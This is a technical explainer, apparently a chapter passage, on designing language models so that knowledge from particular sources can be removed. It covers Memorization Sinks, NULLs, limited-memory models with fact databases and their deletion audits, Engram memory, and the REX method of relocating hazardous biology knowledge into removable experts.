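GRAM's modules are much smaller than FlexOlmo's experts, but Roland and colleagues tried no more than 20 at once, each for a topic in children's stories. Wikipedia alone has millions of articles, and a deletion request may concern any one of them. A group at Carnegie Mellon University has proposed two designs for handling this many sources. In both, all sources train one shared set of neurons, the backbone, and each source also trains its own small selection from a common pool of extra neurons. The designs grew out of a criticism of hard partitions, in which forget data trains only the removable neurons and all other data trains only the kept ones.

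### What goes wrong with a hard partition

Ghosal and colleagues built a hard partition into the small model they had used to study entanglement, and trained it on the same children's stories. In each MLP, the repeated stories could change only the "memorization" neurons, and the stories that appeared once could change only the "generalization" neurons. The model used all the neurons for every prediction.

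The resulting model predicted new stories worse than an ordinary model, even with no neurons removed. A repeated story teaches ordinary English as well as its own plot, but the general neurons learned nothing from it. They missed something useful, because an ordinary model trained with the repeated stories did better on new ones than a model trained without them. The loss would probably be smaller for a restricted domain, which would normally make up much less of the training data than these repeats did. But any good source that a developer deliberately repeats would still have this problem.

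Deleting the memorization neurons then made the model still worse on new stories, and the damage grew as training went on. This is more surprising, since those neurons had learned nothing from the stories that appeared once, and so we would expect the model to work without them.

### Co-adaptation with two weights

The cause is co-adaptation, which a network with only two weights is enough to show. Let the prediction be $(a+b)x$, where $a$ is the kept weight and $b$ the removable one. The right answer on retained data is $y=x$. Suppose that forget data has already set $b$ to 0.3, and that retained data can change only $a$. With half the squared error as the loss and $x=1$, each training step is

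$$a \leftarrow a + \eta\,(1 - 0.3 - a).$$

The kept weight therefore approaches 0.7. The complete network then has no error, because $0.7+0.3=1$, but ablating $b$ leaves an output of $0.7x$ and an error of $0.3x$. A network without $b$ would have learned $a=1$. Ablation fails here even though the partition worked as designed and no forget data ever changed $a$.

If $a$ starts at 0 and $x=1$, the difference between the ablated network and the one that never had $b$ is $0.3\,(1-(1-\eta)^N)$ after $N$ steps. With $\eta=0.01$, the difference is about 0.03 after 10 steps and 0.19 after 100, and it levels off at 0.3. This matches the growing damage in the story experiment.

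Ghosal and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 makes the same point about a linear network with two layers, the first of them fixed. Let $f_d$ be the ablated network, $\tilde f$ the retrained reference, $N$ the number of steps since the removable neurons last changed, and $c$ the smallest dot product between any two training inputs, which has to be positive. The full version of the theorem gives

$$\|f_d(x)-\tilde f(x)\| \;\ge\; N\,\eta\,(1-\eta)^N c^2\,\|x\|.$$

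For small $N$ the bound grows roughly in proportion to $N$. It peaks at about $N=1/\eta$ and then shrinks towards zero, so it doesn't show that the damage keeps growing or even lasts. The proof also relies on a lemma that is false in general, because a combination of the training inputs need not be similar to each of them. The damage is permanent in the two-weight example, which doesn't need the lemma.

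### Three ways to reduce it

SGTM addresses this objection by setting the removable weights to zero on labelled retained data. In the example, the error on such data is then $1-a$, so the kept weight $a$ is trained to 1 and ablation does no harm.

However, Shilov and colleagues labelled only 10% of the non-biology articles in their Wikipedia test, and the other 90% went through the complete network. If $b$ stayed at 0.3 on those articles, $a$ would settle at $0.1\times1+0.9\times0.7=0.73$, barely better than 0.7. But unlabelled data also trains $b$, so training moves towards $a=1$ and $b=0$, the only weights that suit both kinds of batch, unless forget data keeps pushing $b$ back up. In a real network, the removable neurons can also be active on biology and nearly inactive on everything else, so that removing them does little harm to general knowledge. SGTM lost only a little general knowledge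 after ablation, so one or both of these effects probably occurred.

The objection about lost training signal still applies to SGTM, because the kept neurons can't learn any English from labelled biology articles. GRAM addresses both objections, because restricted data sometimes updates its core, which trains both with and without modules.

Training after the deletion can also repair the damage. Cloud and colleagues did this for their larger model with only 32 steps on web text. This quick recovery suggests that the kept weights still held most of the general knowledge and were only badly adjusted, like the weight of 0.7 in the example. But the repair needs retained data and must be repeated after every deletion, which is inconvenient if requests arrive one article at a time.

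### From mislabelled images to Memorization Sinks

The idea of giving each example its own neurons came from work on image classifiers. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) gave random wrong labels to 10% of the training images. A network can reproduce a random label only by memorising it, so these images made memorisation easy to measure. The researchers reset one layer at a time and retrained it only on correctly labelled images. For most layers, the network still gave almost all the memorised wrong labels, so those layers were not essential to storing them.

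They then tried to choose where memorisation happened. In example-tied dropout, most neurons are always active, and the rest are active only for the particular images assigned to them. After training, they switched off all the assigned neurons. This reduced the share of wrong labels the network reproduced from 100% to 0.1% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 99% to 3% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Accuracy on correctly labelled images fell only slightly, and the images the network now got wrong were mostly unusual or ambiguous. A network probably has to memorise odd examples even when their labels are right, so this kind of removal can also erase rare but legitimate knowledge.

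Memorization Sinks (MemSinks) adapts the method to language models and natural text. Ghosal and colleagues made 70% of the neurons in each MLP general and put the other 30% in a pool of sinks. Each text has an identifier that determines its mask, the fixed list of sinks that are active whenever the model trains on that text. In the story experiment, each mask contained 30% of the pool, or about 370 of 1,230 sinks per layer. For larger training sets, the identifier is a number computed from the text's tokens (a hash), so exact copies always get the same mask.

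Ideally, each text would have its own neurons, but the network would then have to grow with the training set. Ghosal and colleagues describe the masks as a low-dimensional projection of this ideal. Many texts share each sink, but two texts almost never have the same combination of sinks.

Training on a repeated story changes the general neurons as well as the story's own sinks, so what the model learns about English from the story isn't lost. The active sinks also differ from text to text, which makes it hard for the general neurons to depend on any particular sink.

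### Why one text's facts collect in its sinks

The backbone can memorise a text, but training on other texts erases that memory, and this erasure produces the separation. Suppose an article returns once every 1,000 steps and contains a fact found nowhere else. In the backbone, one update strengthens the memory of the fact and the other 999 tend to weaken it. A sink that is active on 30% of texts gets the same strengthening update but only about 300 weakening ones. Nearly every text supports a grammatical rule, however, so the backbone gets about 1,000 useful updates for the rule and the sink only about 300.

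Maini and colleagues had seen strong interference of this kind in their image classifiers. While one network was memorising the wrong labels, the average gradients from mislabelled and correctly labelled images pointed in nearly opposite directions in every layer; their cosine similarity was mostly below −0.75. Natural text conflicts less with its neighbours than a wrong label does, so the effect in language models may be weaker.

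Once an article's sinks hold its unique fact, the complete model already predicts that fact when the article appears again in training. The error is then small, so training does little to make the backbone relearn what it has forgotten. This is the same process as co-adaptation, but it helps here because the sinks supply something the backbone should not learn. In the two-weight example, the removable weight supplied part of what the kept weight should have learned in full.

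Ghosal and colleagues tested the account by tracking the loss on one story repeated every 40 training steps. In an ordinary model, the loss repeatedly fell and rose as the model learned and forgot the story. With sinks, the loss stayed lower, and its swings were smaller later in training. In the main story experiment, the loss on repeated stories with all the sinks switched off began to rise late in training, so the backbone was gradually losing what it had memorised earlier.

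They also derived bounds for a simplified MLP. Suppose the model takes $N$ steps in all and sees the memorised text in $k$ of them, and a sink is active on a fraction $p$ of other texts. The contributions to the score of the memorised next token satisfy

$$\text{backbone} \le \eta k(1-c_{\min}) - \eta(N-k)\,\epsilon\,c_{\min},$$

$$\text{sinks} \ge \eta k(1-c_{\max}) - \eta(N-k)\,p\,\epsilon\,c_{\max}.$$

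Here $\epsilon$ is the similarity between texts, and $c_{\min}$ and $c_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest probabilities the model can give a token. Lowering $p$ protects the sinks and leaves the backbone's bound unchanged. But the bounds guarantee that the sinks hold more of the memory only if $p$ is below about $c_{\min}/c_{\max}$. That ratio is tiny in a trained language model, which gives some tokens a probability near 1 and most others near 0. The theory therefore explains why sinks should rarely be active, but Ghosal and colleagues had to find a working value of $p$ by experiment. They found that $p=0.3$ worked best and that isolation failed at 0.7.

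### Half of the memorisation gap

In the story experiment, the MemSinks model with its sinks removed predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model trained on the repeated stories. Removing the sinks raised its loss on the repeated stories from almost zero to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised them. Smaller models lost more general ability than larger ones, but they still did better than models treated with the two methods that find and delete neurons after ordinary training. MemSinks also still worked when the identifiers were occasionally wrong.

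Ghosal and colleagues then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 1 billion and 2 billion tokens. Most of the text came from SlimPajama, a large general collection, and the rest included 5,000 children's stories repeated during training. Repetition helped ordinary models predict new stories, but they also memorised the repeated ones, with a loss about 200 times lower than on new stories. At both sizes, MemSinks kept most or all of the benefit of repetition. Ablating the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories, and more in a test with 20 repetitions.

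Judged against the retrained reference, MemSinks reduces memorisation but does not remove it, because the half of this gap that remains is large. Suppose that new stories have a loss of 1.5 per token and repeated ones therefore have a loss of 0.0075. Closing half of the gap would raise the loss on repeated stories to about 0.75. The model would then give each token of a repeated story a typical probability of 0.47, compared with 0.22 for a new story. Over 50 tokens, the repeated text would still be about $10^{16}$ times as likely as comparable new text. The model might no longer recite the story, but anyone comparing losses could easily tell that it had been in the training set.

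Ghosal and colleagues also switched off every sink at once in these tests. They left removing one chosen text while keeping the others to future work. The masks in the story experiment would have made this difficult, because deleting one story's sinks would also have deleted about 30% of every other story's.

Another risk of switching off the whole pool is that the backbone may have learned to depend on the sinks' average contribution. It can't depend on a particular sink, but some sinks were active on every training text. The good results on new stories suggest that this dependence was small.

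### NULLs: a mask for every source

In June 2026 the same group introduced natively unlearnable language models, or NULLs, which use much smaller masks and let developers remove one source at a time. Before training, the developer decides what counts as a source, such as an article, a publisher or a cluster of similar web pages. Each source gets a pseudo-random mask over a large pool of sinks. When the model trains on a source, the backbone and that source's sinks are active and all other sinks are off.

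To choose sinks for a prompt that has no source label, the trained model compares the prompt with a stored average representation of each source's text and activates the sinks of the closest match. To unlearn a source, the developer disables its mask, and the model uses the next-closest source's sinks instead. This takes no further training and no retained data. It also avoids the problem of switching off the whole pool, because the backbone always works with the same number of active sinks as in training.

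The largest test used a model with 1 billion parameters and treated each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles as a separate source. The researchers measured knowledge with fill-in-the-blank prompts and a truth ratio, which is higher when the model gives the true completion more probability relative to false ones. They sorted an article's facts into three kinds and compared the model with one retrained from scratch. The examples in the table are invented and again use the small town whose bridge dates from 1887.

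| Kind of fact | Example | Retrained model | NULLs with the article's mask disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique: only this article states it, and it can't be guessed | The date of the bridge | Doesn't know it | Doesn't know it |
| Inferred: only this article states it, but other knowledge suggests it | The language of the town's newspaper | Still predicts it | Still predicts it |
| Shared: other articles state it too | The name of the river under the bridge | Still knows it | Still knows it |

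The inferred facts make this a demanding test, because a method would lose them if it suppressed everything in the article or blocked every question about the town. NULLs kept the inferred facts and lost the unique ones, and its truth ratios closely matched those of retraining. Few edits to finished models have been compared with retraining in this way, and the comparison is directly relevant to the first two parts of the isolation test.

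The measurements with the article's mask enabled used the correct article's sinks. In ordinary use, the model would have to identify that article from the prompt, and a question that draws on two articles would activate the sinks of only one. The results are therefore better evidence of what the model has stored than of what a user could retrieve.

In further experiments on a quarter of Wikipedia, the researchers shrank the pool but kept the masks the same size, so articles shared more sinks. The model learned fewer unique facts, and slightly more of what it learned leaked into the backbone. When they instead raised the number of sinks per article from 50 to 250 and enlarged the pool in proportion, the truth ratio for unique facts rose from about 1 to about 5.8, while the ratio with the article's mask disabled showed no consistent change. More sinks let the model store more facts without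 making them harder to remove. The NULLs model did about as well on unique facts as an ordinary transformer of the same size, and scored similarly on general benchmarks.

### Forgetting the Harry Potter books

A second test treated all seven Harry Potter books as one source. The researchers sorted C4, a large collection of web pages, into 5,000 clusters by meaning and added the books as one more cluster. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 3.8 billion tokens of this mixture, and a second model of the same size on the web pages alone.

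The NULLs model had a lower loss on the text of the books than the retrained model when the books' mask was enabled, and the two losses matched when it was disabled. The truth ratio on 200 fill-in-the-blank prompts followed the same pattern, so the sinks held both memorized passages and knowledge that the model could use in new wordings.

The researchers also asked the model to continue the first sentence of the series, cut off after "were proud". With the mask enabled, the continuation mentioned Hogwarts, Dudley and Madame Maxime, none of which appear in the prompt. With the mask disabled, it mentioned a city council and an association of colleges instead. The change of subject is clear, although neither continuation makes much sense, as one might expect from a model with so little training.

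The web pages almost certainly include reviews, summaries and fan fiction about Harry Potter. The retrained model could learn from these, and so could the NULLs model through its other clusters. A NULLs model that matches the retrained model has therefore lost only what the books alone supplied, and FlexOlmo has the same limit. Removal also works only on whole sources chosen before training, so if all seven books share one mask, the third can't be removed by itself.

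### Deleting sinks or disabling a mask

The Wikipedia model had 500 backbone neurons and 8,000 sinks, with 100 sinks active per article. If the masks are random and independent, these numbers determine what it would take to physically delete an article's sinks by setting their weights to zero.

Each of one article's 100 sinks has a chance of $100/8000$, or 1.25%, of belonging to a second article's mask as well. Two articles therefore share $100 \times 0.0125 = 1.25$ sinks on average. The probability that they share none is

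$$\prod_{i=0}^{99}\frac{7900-i}{8000-i} \approx 0.28.$$

Zeroing one article's sinks would thus affect about 72% of all other articles, or some 4.3 million. On average, 75,000 articles share each sink, so only an article's combination of sinks is particular to it.

One deletion would still do little harm, because other articles would lose only 1.25 of their 100 sinks on average. But the losses accumulate, and after $n$ deletions the expected share of the pool that survives is $(1-0.0125)^n$.

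| Articles deleted | Share of the pool set to zero | Sinks left to an average remaining article |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25% | 99 |
| 10 | 12% | 88 |
| 55 | 50% | 50 |
| 100 | 72% | 28 |
| 200 | 92% | 8 |

Deleting about 55 of the 6 million articles would remove half the pool. In the experiments on a quarter of Wikipedia, models trained with only 50 sinks per article had a truth ratio of about 1 on unique facts. Those models were trained with few sinks rather than losing them later, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that 55 deletions could destroy much of the article-specific knowledge in the whole model.

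NULLs avoids this damage by disabling the article's mask and leaving the weights unchanged. Other articles keep all their sinks, and the developer can disable any number of masks. But the removed article's knowledge stays in the weights. If the developer runs the model on its own servers and controls the masks, users may never reach that knowledge. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone who knows the rule that generates the masks can re-enable the article's mask without training. Someone who doesn't know the rule might still find a suitable mask by searching for sinks that lower the loss on a few sentences from the article. The group's tests with adversarial prompts and fine-tuning kept the mask disabled, so they don't cover either attack.

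Whether disabling a mask satisfies a deletion request therefore depends on who holds the file, and perhaps on whether weights shaped by someone's data legally count as a copy of it. Physically deleting the neurons without side effects would require masks that don't overlap, and 8,000 sinks are only enough for 80 such masks of 100 sinks each.

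## Keeping facts in a separate memory

Sinks are hard to delete physically because articles share them, but a database can store each fact in its own entry. If a language model looked facts up in a database instead of storing them in its weights, a developer could remove a fact by deleting its entry. This would take no training and no retained data, and the developer could reverse it by putting the entry back. It only works if the weights don't also store the fact.

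Adding a database to a normal model doesn't meet that condition. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. But the model has usually already learned much of the same material in training. If the developer deletes the document about the small town, the model may still give 1887 as the date of its bridge. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2026) therefore changes pretraining so that the model learns to look facts up rather than memorise them.

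### Training a model to look facts up

A Limited Memory Language Model (LMLM) uses a database of facts, each made up of an entity, a relation and a value, such as (Napoleon, Birth Date) → August 15, 1769. Zhao and colleagues built theirs in four steps:

1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, marked the facts in a small set of passages. After filtering out the most doubtful annotations, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the rest and used it to annotate about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia.
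2. They collected the marked facts in a database, which came to 54.6 million entries.
3. They inserted a lookup before each fact in the training text. "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769" became "Napoleon was born on", then a query for Napoleon's birth date, then the value from the database, then the date from the original sentence.
4. They trained a model from scratch on this text, leaving the returned values out of the loss:

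$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

Here $m_t$ is 0 for the tokens of a returned value and for the marker that closes the lookup, and 1 for all other tokens. The model thus learns when to make a lookup and what query to use, but is not directly trained to produce the returned value.

The date in the original sentence still counts towards the loss, but the model can copy it from the returned value, which is already in the context. Training therefore does little to store the date in the weights. MemSinks relies on a similar effect.

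When the trained model writes a query, a separate program compares it with the database entries and inserts the value of the closest match. If no entry is similar enough, the program returns "unknown". To make the model forget a fact, the developer deletes the fact's entry.

### What the weights still know

Zhao and colleagues trained models with 124 to 382 million parameters. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a successor from the same group, replaces the three-part facts with free-form pieces of text and queries the database with an activation vector instead of words. Its models have 135 and 360 million parameters, and its largest database has 2.2 billion entries.

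The table compares the larger model from each paper with an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text. FactScore is the share of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports. T-REx tests how well the model completes factual statements, TriviaQA contains general trivia questions, and PopQA's questions are mostly about little-known people and things. All scores are percentages.

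| Model and test | Ordinary model | With database | Database switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMLM, FactScore | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| LMLM, T-REx | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |
| Co-LMLM, FactScore | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |
| Co-LMLM, T-REx | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| Co-LMLM, TriviaQA | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| Co-LMLM, PopQA | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |

The database makes these small models more accurate. With it, the 382-million-parameter LMLM comes close to Llama 2 7B, which scores 34.0 on FactScore and 60.5 on T-REx.

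Both papers also treat the drop in scores when the database is off as evidence that the facts have moved out of the weights. But much of this drop only reflects what the database adds. To find out whether the weights hold fewer facts than usual, we should compare the last column with the first. On T-REx and TriviaQA, they seem to hold fewer. On PopQA, Co-LMLM without its database does almost as well as the ordinary model, and on FactScore it does better. Perhaps neither model had memorised many of those facts and both were mostly guessing.

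Guessing could also explain part of the 38.5% on T-REx. When Zhao and colleagues ranked facts by how much a lookup helped, one of the least useful lookups was for the prefecture that contains Kagoshima District, Kagoshima. The model would still answer correctly if that entry were deleted, and a model retrained without the fact probably would too. Zhao and colleagues accept, though, that some factual knowledge remains in the weights.

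They tested deletion on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. They taught a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to use lookups, fine-tuned it on annotated biographies, and then deleted the entries for 5% of the data. TOFU's statistical test found no detectable difference between the result and a model trained without that data ($p=0.31$, where a value below 0.05 counts as detectable). The deletion did not reduce the model's general usefulness. NPO also passed the test ($p=0.14$), but its usefulness score was 0.45, compared with 0.60 for the original model. Feldman and colleagues report a similar success for Co-LMLM.

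The fine-tuning provides more direct evidence. With ordinary training, the loss on the authors' details fell quickly as the model memorised them, but with the LMLM method it stayed high.

The test was favourable, however, because GPT-4o had annotated all the biographies and the researchers assumed that the database contained every fact in them. A cheaper annotator working through billions of tokens will miss some facts, and the model will then learn those in its weights. Zhao and colleagues inspected 50 T-REx lookups and found that 10% had failed because the database lacked the entry.

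### Auditing a deletion

TOFU gives one overall result for a deletion, which doesn't show how the model arrived at any correct answers that remain. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, separated the possible routes by testing each fact in three conditions:

- **FULL:** the database is complete and lookups work.
- **DEL-ON:** the fact is gone from the database, but lookups still work.
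- **DEL-OFF:** the fact is gone and lookups are disabled, so the model has only its weights.

Write $o$ for the right answer to a question about fact $f$, and $Y(f,c)$ for the model's answer in condition $c$. The audit defines two quantities, each equal to 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise:

$$L(f) = \mathbb{I}[Y(f,\text{DEL-OFF}) = o],$$

$$R(f) = \mathbb{I}[Y(f,\text{DEL-ON}) = o \ \text{and}\ Y(f,\text{DEL-OFF}) \neq o].$$

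$L$ records leakage from the weights, and $R$ records answers that the model gets right only because it can still search the database.

Raeesi and Roed ran the audit on the released 382-million-parameter LMLM. They used 100 facts from its own database and built twelve small databases, four each about countries, politicians and sports. In each set of four, Base held only the facts, and Alias held them under alternative names. Collision added similar entries with different answers, and Noise added differently worded entries with the same answer. To delete a fact, they removed its entry and every entry that stated the same fact under another name for the subject or relation.

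The Noise database about countries has an entry giving Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States. With the full database, a lookup for the capital can find this entry directly. The audit then deletes it, but leaves another entry that gives Washington, D.C. as the seat of government of the "Government of United States", because its subject and relation are different. In DEL-ON, the search program returned this second entry and the model still answered "Washington, D.C." If the model gets the answer wrong in DEL-OFF, as it did for almost every fact in this database, then $L=0$ and $R=1$, meaning that by this measure the fact has survived in the database and not in the weights.

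In the Collision version, the closest remaining entry listed New York City as the largest city in the United States, and the model named it as the capital. $L$ and $R$ are both 0, so the deletion passes the audit, even though the user gets a false answer instead of "unknown".

The researchers made 12,228 comparisons, using six wordings of the question for each of 2,038 deleted entries. With lookups disabled, the model gave the deleted answer 0.11% of the time. The table shows how often the model was right before deletion and how often right answers survived by either route.

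| Database | Right with full database | Right after deletion ($L+R$) |
|---|---|---|
| Released LMLM database | about 46% | 0.7% |
| Base | about 33% | 3.7% |
| Alias | about 33% | 6.2% |
| Collision | about 46% | 7.2% |
| Noise | about 33% | 13.6% |

The second column matters because deletion can be tested only on questions the model could answer beforehand. The number of right answers after deletion was about 1.5% of the number before it on the released database, but about 40% on Noise. The Noise average also combines very different results. For countries, about 35% of all answers were still right after deletion, as were 46% of answers to direct questions. The politicians version scored almost zero even with its full database, so it lowered the average without testing deletion.

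The 0.11% figure is probably too low. The audit counts an answer only if it matches exactly, and without lookups the model tended to write longer text. In one group of 100 country questions, its output contained on average 18% of the words in the right answer, yet the audit recorded no leakage. Some of these matches may have been common words or lucky guesses. The strict scoring helps explain why the same model scored near zero here but 38.5% on T-REx, which accepts an answer anywhere in the first five content words.

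The $R$ figures may be too high for some uses because Raeesi and Roed set the search program to return the closest entry even when nothing passed the similarity threshold. A program that returned "unknown" in those cases might let fewer deleted facts through.

Whether these survivals count as failures depends on what the forget data include. If the request was to delete only one record, the entry about the seat of government is retained data, and a model retrained without the record could still use it. If the request was to remove the fact itself, deleting one record was not enough. Raeesi and Roed suggest also deleting any entry whose embedding is close enough to the deleted one. This might remove the entry about the seat of government, but it might also remove the one about the largest city, so even with a database, someone has to decide how much related knowledge to lose.

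### Memories inside the network

Researchers have also built large memories into the network itself. A key-value memory layer contains many learned pairs of vectors, each made up of a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It turns the current activation into a query $q$, finds the small set $T$ of keys that match best, and adds up their values:

$$y=\sum_{i\in T} s_i v_i, \qquad s_i=\frac{e^{q\cdot k_i}}{\sum_{j\in T}e^{q\cdot k_j}}.$$

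Deleting the pairs that a fact uses could also affect other facts. Each token uses only a few pairs, but this sparsity doesn't limit how many facts can share a pair. Feldman and colleagues note that nobody can inspect or edit such memories directly, as they can a database of text.

A 2025 method called sparse memory fine-tuning updates only a few pairs when the model learns something new, to avoid disturbing what the model already knows. Even if this works, deleting the updated pairs might not remove the new knowledge, and older facts might not have pairs of their own.

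Engram, a memory that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University introduced in January 2026, is indexed by short phrases. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe how it takes the last two or three tokens at each position and uses a fixed formula, a hash, to select rows from several large tables. The rows together form a vector $e$, and the network adds

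$$\alpha\, W_V e$$

to its activations, before a small further processing step. The gate $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how well the retrieved vector fits the context. After "Princess of Wales", for example, the model can retrieve a representation of the whole phrase instead of building one over several layers.

Cheng and colleagues switched off the entire Engram memory, which holds 5.7 billion of their model's 27 billion parameters. The model kept only 29–44% of its scores on factual tests but 81–93% on reading comprehension. They conclude that Engram is the main store of factual knowledge. But the rest of the network had always trained with the memory on, so some of the loss could come from co-adaptation, as they partly acknowledge.

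Engram also seems to do more than store facts. A model with Engram scored 5.0 points higher on a set of hard reasoning tasks than a model of the same size without it, but only 1.9 points higher on TriviaQA and 0.2 points higher on PopQA, which both test factual recall. Cheng and colleagues did not test deleting individual facts in their main experiments.

Deleting a row would be a poor way to remove a fact. A row belongs to a phrase and serves every fact the model expresses with that phrase. Unrelated phrases also share rows, because the tables are far too small to give every possible phrase its own. Cheng and colleagues' vocabulary allows about $10^{15}$ three-token sequences. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later model with 196 billion Engram parameters, in which each table has about 16 million rows.

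Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed in *EngramEdit* that facts in this kind of memory can at least be overwritten. Their method calculates how the retrieved vector must change for the model to give a new answer to several wordings of a prompt, then spreads that change over the rows involved, with larger penalties for changing rows that other text often uses. After 2,000 edits, the model gave the new answer 99.5% of the time for the original wordings and 97.0% for wordings not used in editing. Accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 86.8% to 85.2%.

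This method replaces a fact rather than deleting it. When Cai and colleagues restored a fact's original rows, the model again favoured the old answer on average. The new answer therefore depended on the edited rows, but the test doesn't show whether the rest of the network still holds the old fact. A developer removing a person's address would also have to decide what the model should say instead.

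*Memory Adapters Enable Fast, Flexible Knowledge Unlearning in LLMs*, by Grimes, Kuo and colleagues (ICML 2026), presents memory adapters, which are designed for deletion. During fine-tuning, each document's updates go into small, separate sets of parameters. The developer can then remove any combination of documents immediately, or exclude particular documents for a single query. Grimes and colleagues report strong unlearning results on the TOFU benchmark. But the adapters isolate only what the model learns during fine-tuning, so removing a document's parameters doesn't affect anything the base model had already learned about the subject. *Knowledge Externalization* attempts a separate task, moving existing knowledge out of trained models that handle images and text.

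### Facts and skills

A table suits facts with a clear subject and a short answer, such as a birth date, an address or the year a bridge opened. A developer can read the entry, check its source and delete it. Zhao and colleagues found that moving more facts of this kind into the database kept improving factual accuracy, with no loss of language understanding.

To work out whether a bridge can carry a heavy lorry, an engineer needs some facts, such as the strength of steel, but also has to choose a method, notice which assumptions don't apply and carry out the calculation. A database could store a written procedure, and Co-LMLM's free-form entries would allow longer text than a three-part fact, but the ability to follow the procedure or adapt it to an unusual bridge would still be in the weights.

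An experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows this division. They changed some facts in the database and tested whether an LMLM could answer questions that require several facts in a row, including the changed ones. It got 69.6% right without any update to its weights for the new facts, but they first had to fine-tune it on 5,334 examples to teach it to chain lookups. That skill was in the weights, so deleting database entries would not remove it.

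The database also doesn't store the wording of a text. LMLM training masks the returned values but trains the model on the rest of each article, so the weights can memorise a newspaper's prose even if every name and date is in the database. Deleting the entries might satisfy a person who wants private details removed, but not a publisher who objects to the model reproducing its articles.

For dangerous biology, a database could hold the names of organisms and the quantities in a recipe. The model would still learn from the surrounding text how to plan an experiment or work out why one failed. It might also use related knowledge to reconstruct some of the facts deleted from the database. GRAM's modules train on whole documents, so they can hold skills as well as facts, but their contents are much harder to inspect than a database's.

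## Moving knowledge into removable parts after pretraining

A developer who already has a finished model can't use GRAM, NULLs or an LMLM without training another. The alternative is to attach a new component to the finished model, move the unwanted knowledge into it and then delete the component. If this worked, it would be as convenient as editing a finished model, and the developer could restore the component for approved users.

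### Why a new component stays empty

Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* that further training of a model tends to reuse the neurons that already hold the information, because this is easier than using new ones.

The network with two weights shows why. Its prediction is $(a+b)x$, where $a$ is now an original weight and $b$ a new one, and the right answer on hazardous data is $y=x$. Ordinary training has already set $a=1$. If the developer adds $b$ with a starting value of 0 and lets hazardous data change only $b$, the error is already zero, so the gradient is zero and $b$ stays at 0.

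The developer therefore has to weaken $a$ first. If $a$ drops to 0.5 and only $b$ can change, training raises $b$ to 0.5 and the complete network's output is correct again. Deleting $b$ then leaves an output of $0.5x$, so half of the knowledge is still in the original weight. Putting knowledge into the new component is easier than removing it from the old parameters, where the developer faces the same entanglement as with other methods for editing finished models.

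### How REX works

REX (Relocating into Removable Experts) is a method from Shanghai AI Laboratory for mixture-of-experts models, which Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tested on Qwen3.5, Intern-S2 and Gemma 4. These are open models, and the Qwen and Gemma versions have 35 and 26 billion parameters. Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 have 256 experts in each layer and Gemma 4 has 128. In all three, the router picks eight for each token. REX adds eight new experts to every layer and proceeds as follows:

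1. Count how often the router picks each original expert on hazardous text and on general web text. In each layer, copy the eight experts with the largest difference between the two frequencies. Some experts are busy on all text, and copying those would put nothing specific to biology in the new experts.
2. Weaken the eight originals by multiplying them by a fixed factor between 0.3 and 0.7. At full strength, they would compete with their copies for hazardous tokens. Setting them to zero would severely damage general ability.
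3. Train on both kinds of text with masked updates, a rule borrowed from SGTM. Hazardous text can change only the new experts, general text can change only the original ones, and both can change the router. On general text, the program also hides the new experts from the router. Everything else in the model stays frozen.
4. During this training, add two penalties that steer the router.
5. Delete the new experts.
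6. Apply RMU to the MLPs in three early layers of the remaining model.

The first penalty, the mass loss, concerns how much the model relies on the new experts. Let $\bar z$ be their average share of the weight that the router gives to its eight chosen experts. The penalty is

$$\lambda_h\max(0,\ \tau_h-\bar z)\ \text{ on hazardous text}, \qquad \lambda_s\max(0,\ \bar z-\tau_s)\ \text{ on general text}.$$

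On Qwen3.5, a penalty applies when the new experts get less than 75% of the weight on hazardous text ($\tau_h = 0.75$) or more than 2% on general text ($\tau_s = 0.02$).

A low average doesn't stop the router from choosing a new expert and giving it a small weight. This matters because nothing hides the new experts from general text once training is over. The second penalty, the rank loss, therefore acts on the choice itself:

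$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\ \delta-(s_8-h_{\max})\big)\big].$$

Here $h_{\max}$ is the router's highest score for any new expert, and $s_8$ is its eighth-highest score among the original experts. With $\delta=0.1$, every new expert has to score at least 0.1 below this cut-off on general text to avoid the penalty.

The steering worked fairly well for biology, raising the new experts' share of the weight on biology text from 17–27% to 65–76%. For cybersecurity, the share reached only 35–47%, perhaps because there was much less training text (7 million hazardous tokens, compared with about 160 million for biology).

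### What REX removes and restores

Jin and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP, at each stage. They also applied RMU to the original models, with the same settings as in step 6, to measure the effect of the clean-up alone.

| Model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| After training, with the new experts | 81.8% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
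| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| New experts put back after RMU | 80.8% | 61.9% | 71.0% |
| RMU alone on the original | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |

The finished public models score close to the 25% expected from guessing. On Qwen3.5, putting the new experts back recovers nearly all of the original score without further training. Very few methods for finished models allow this kind of recovery.

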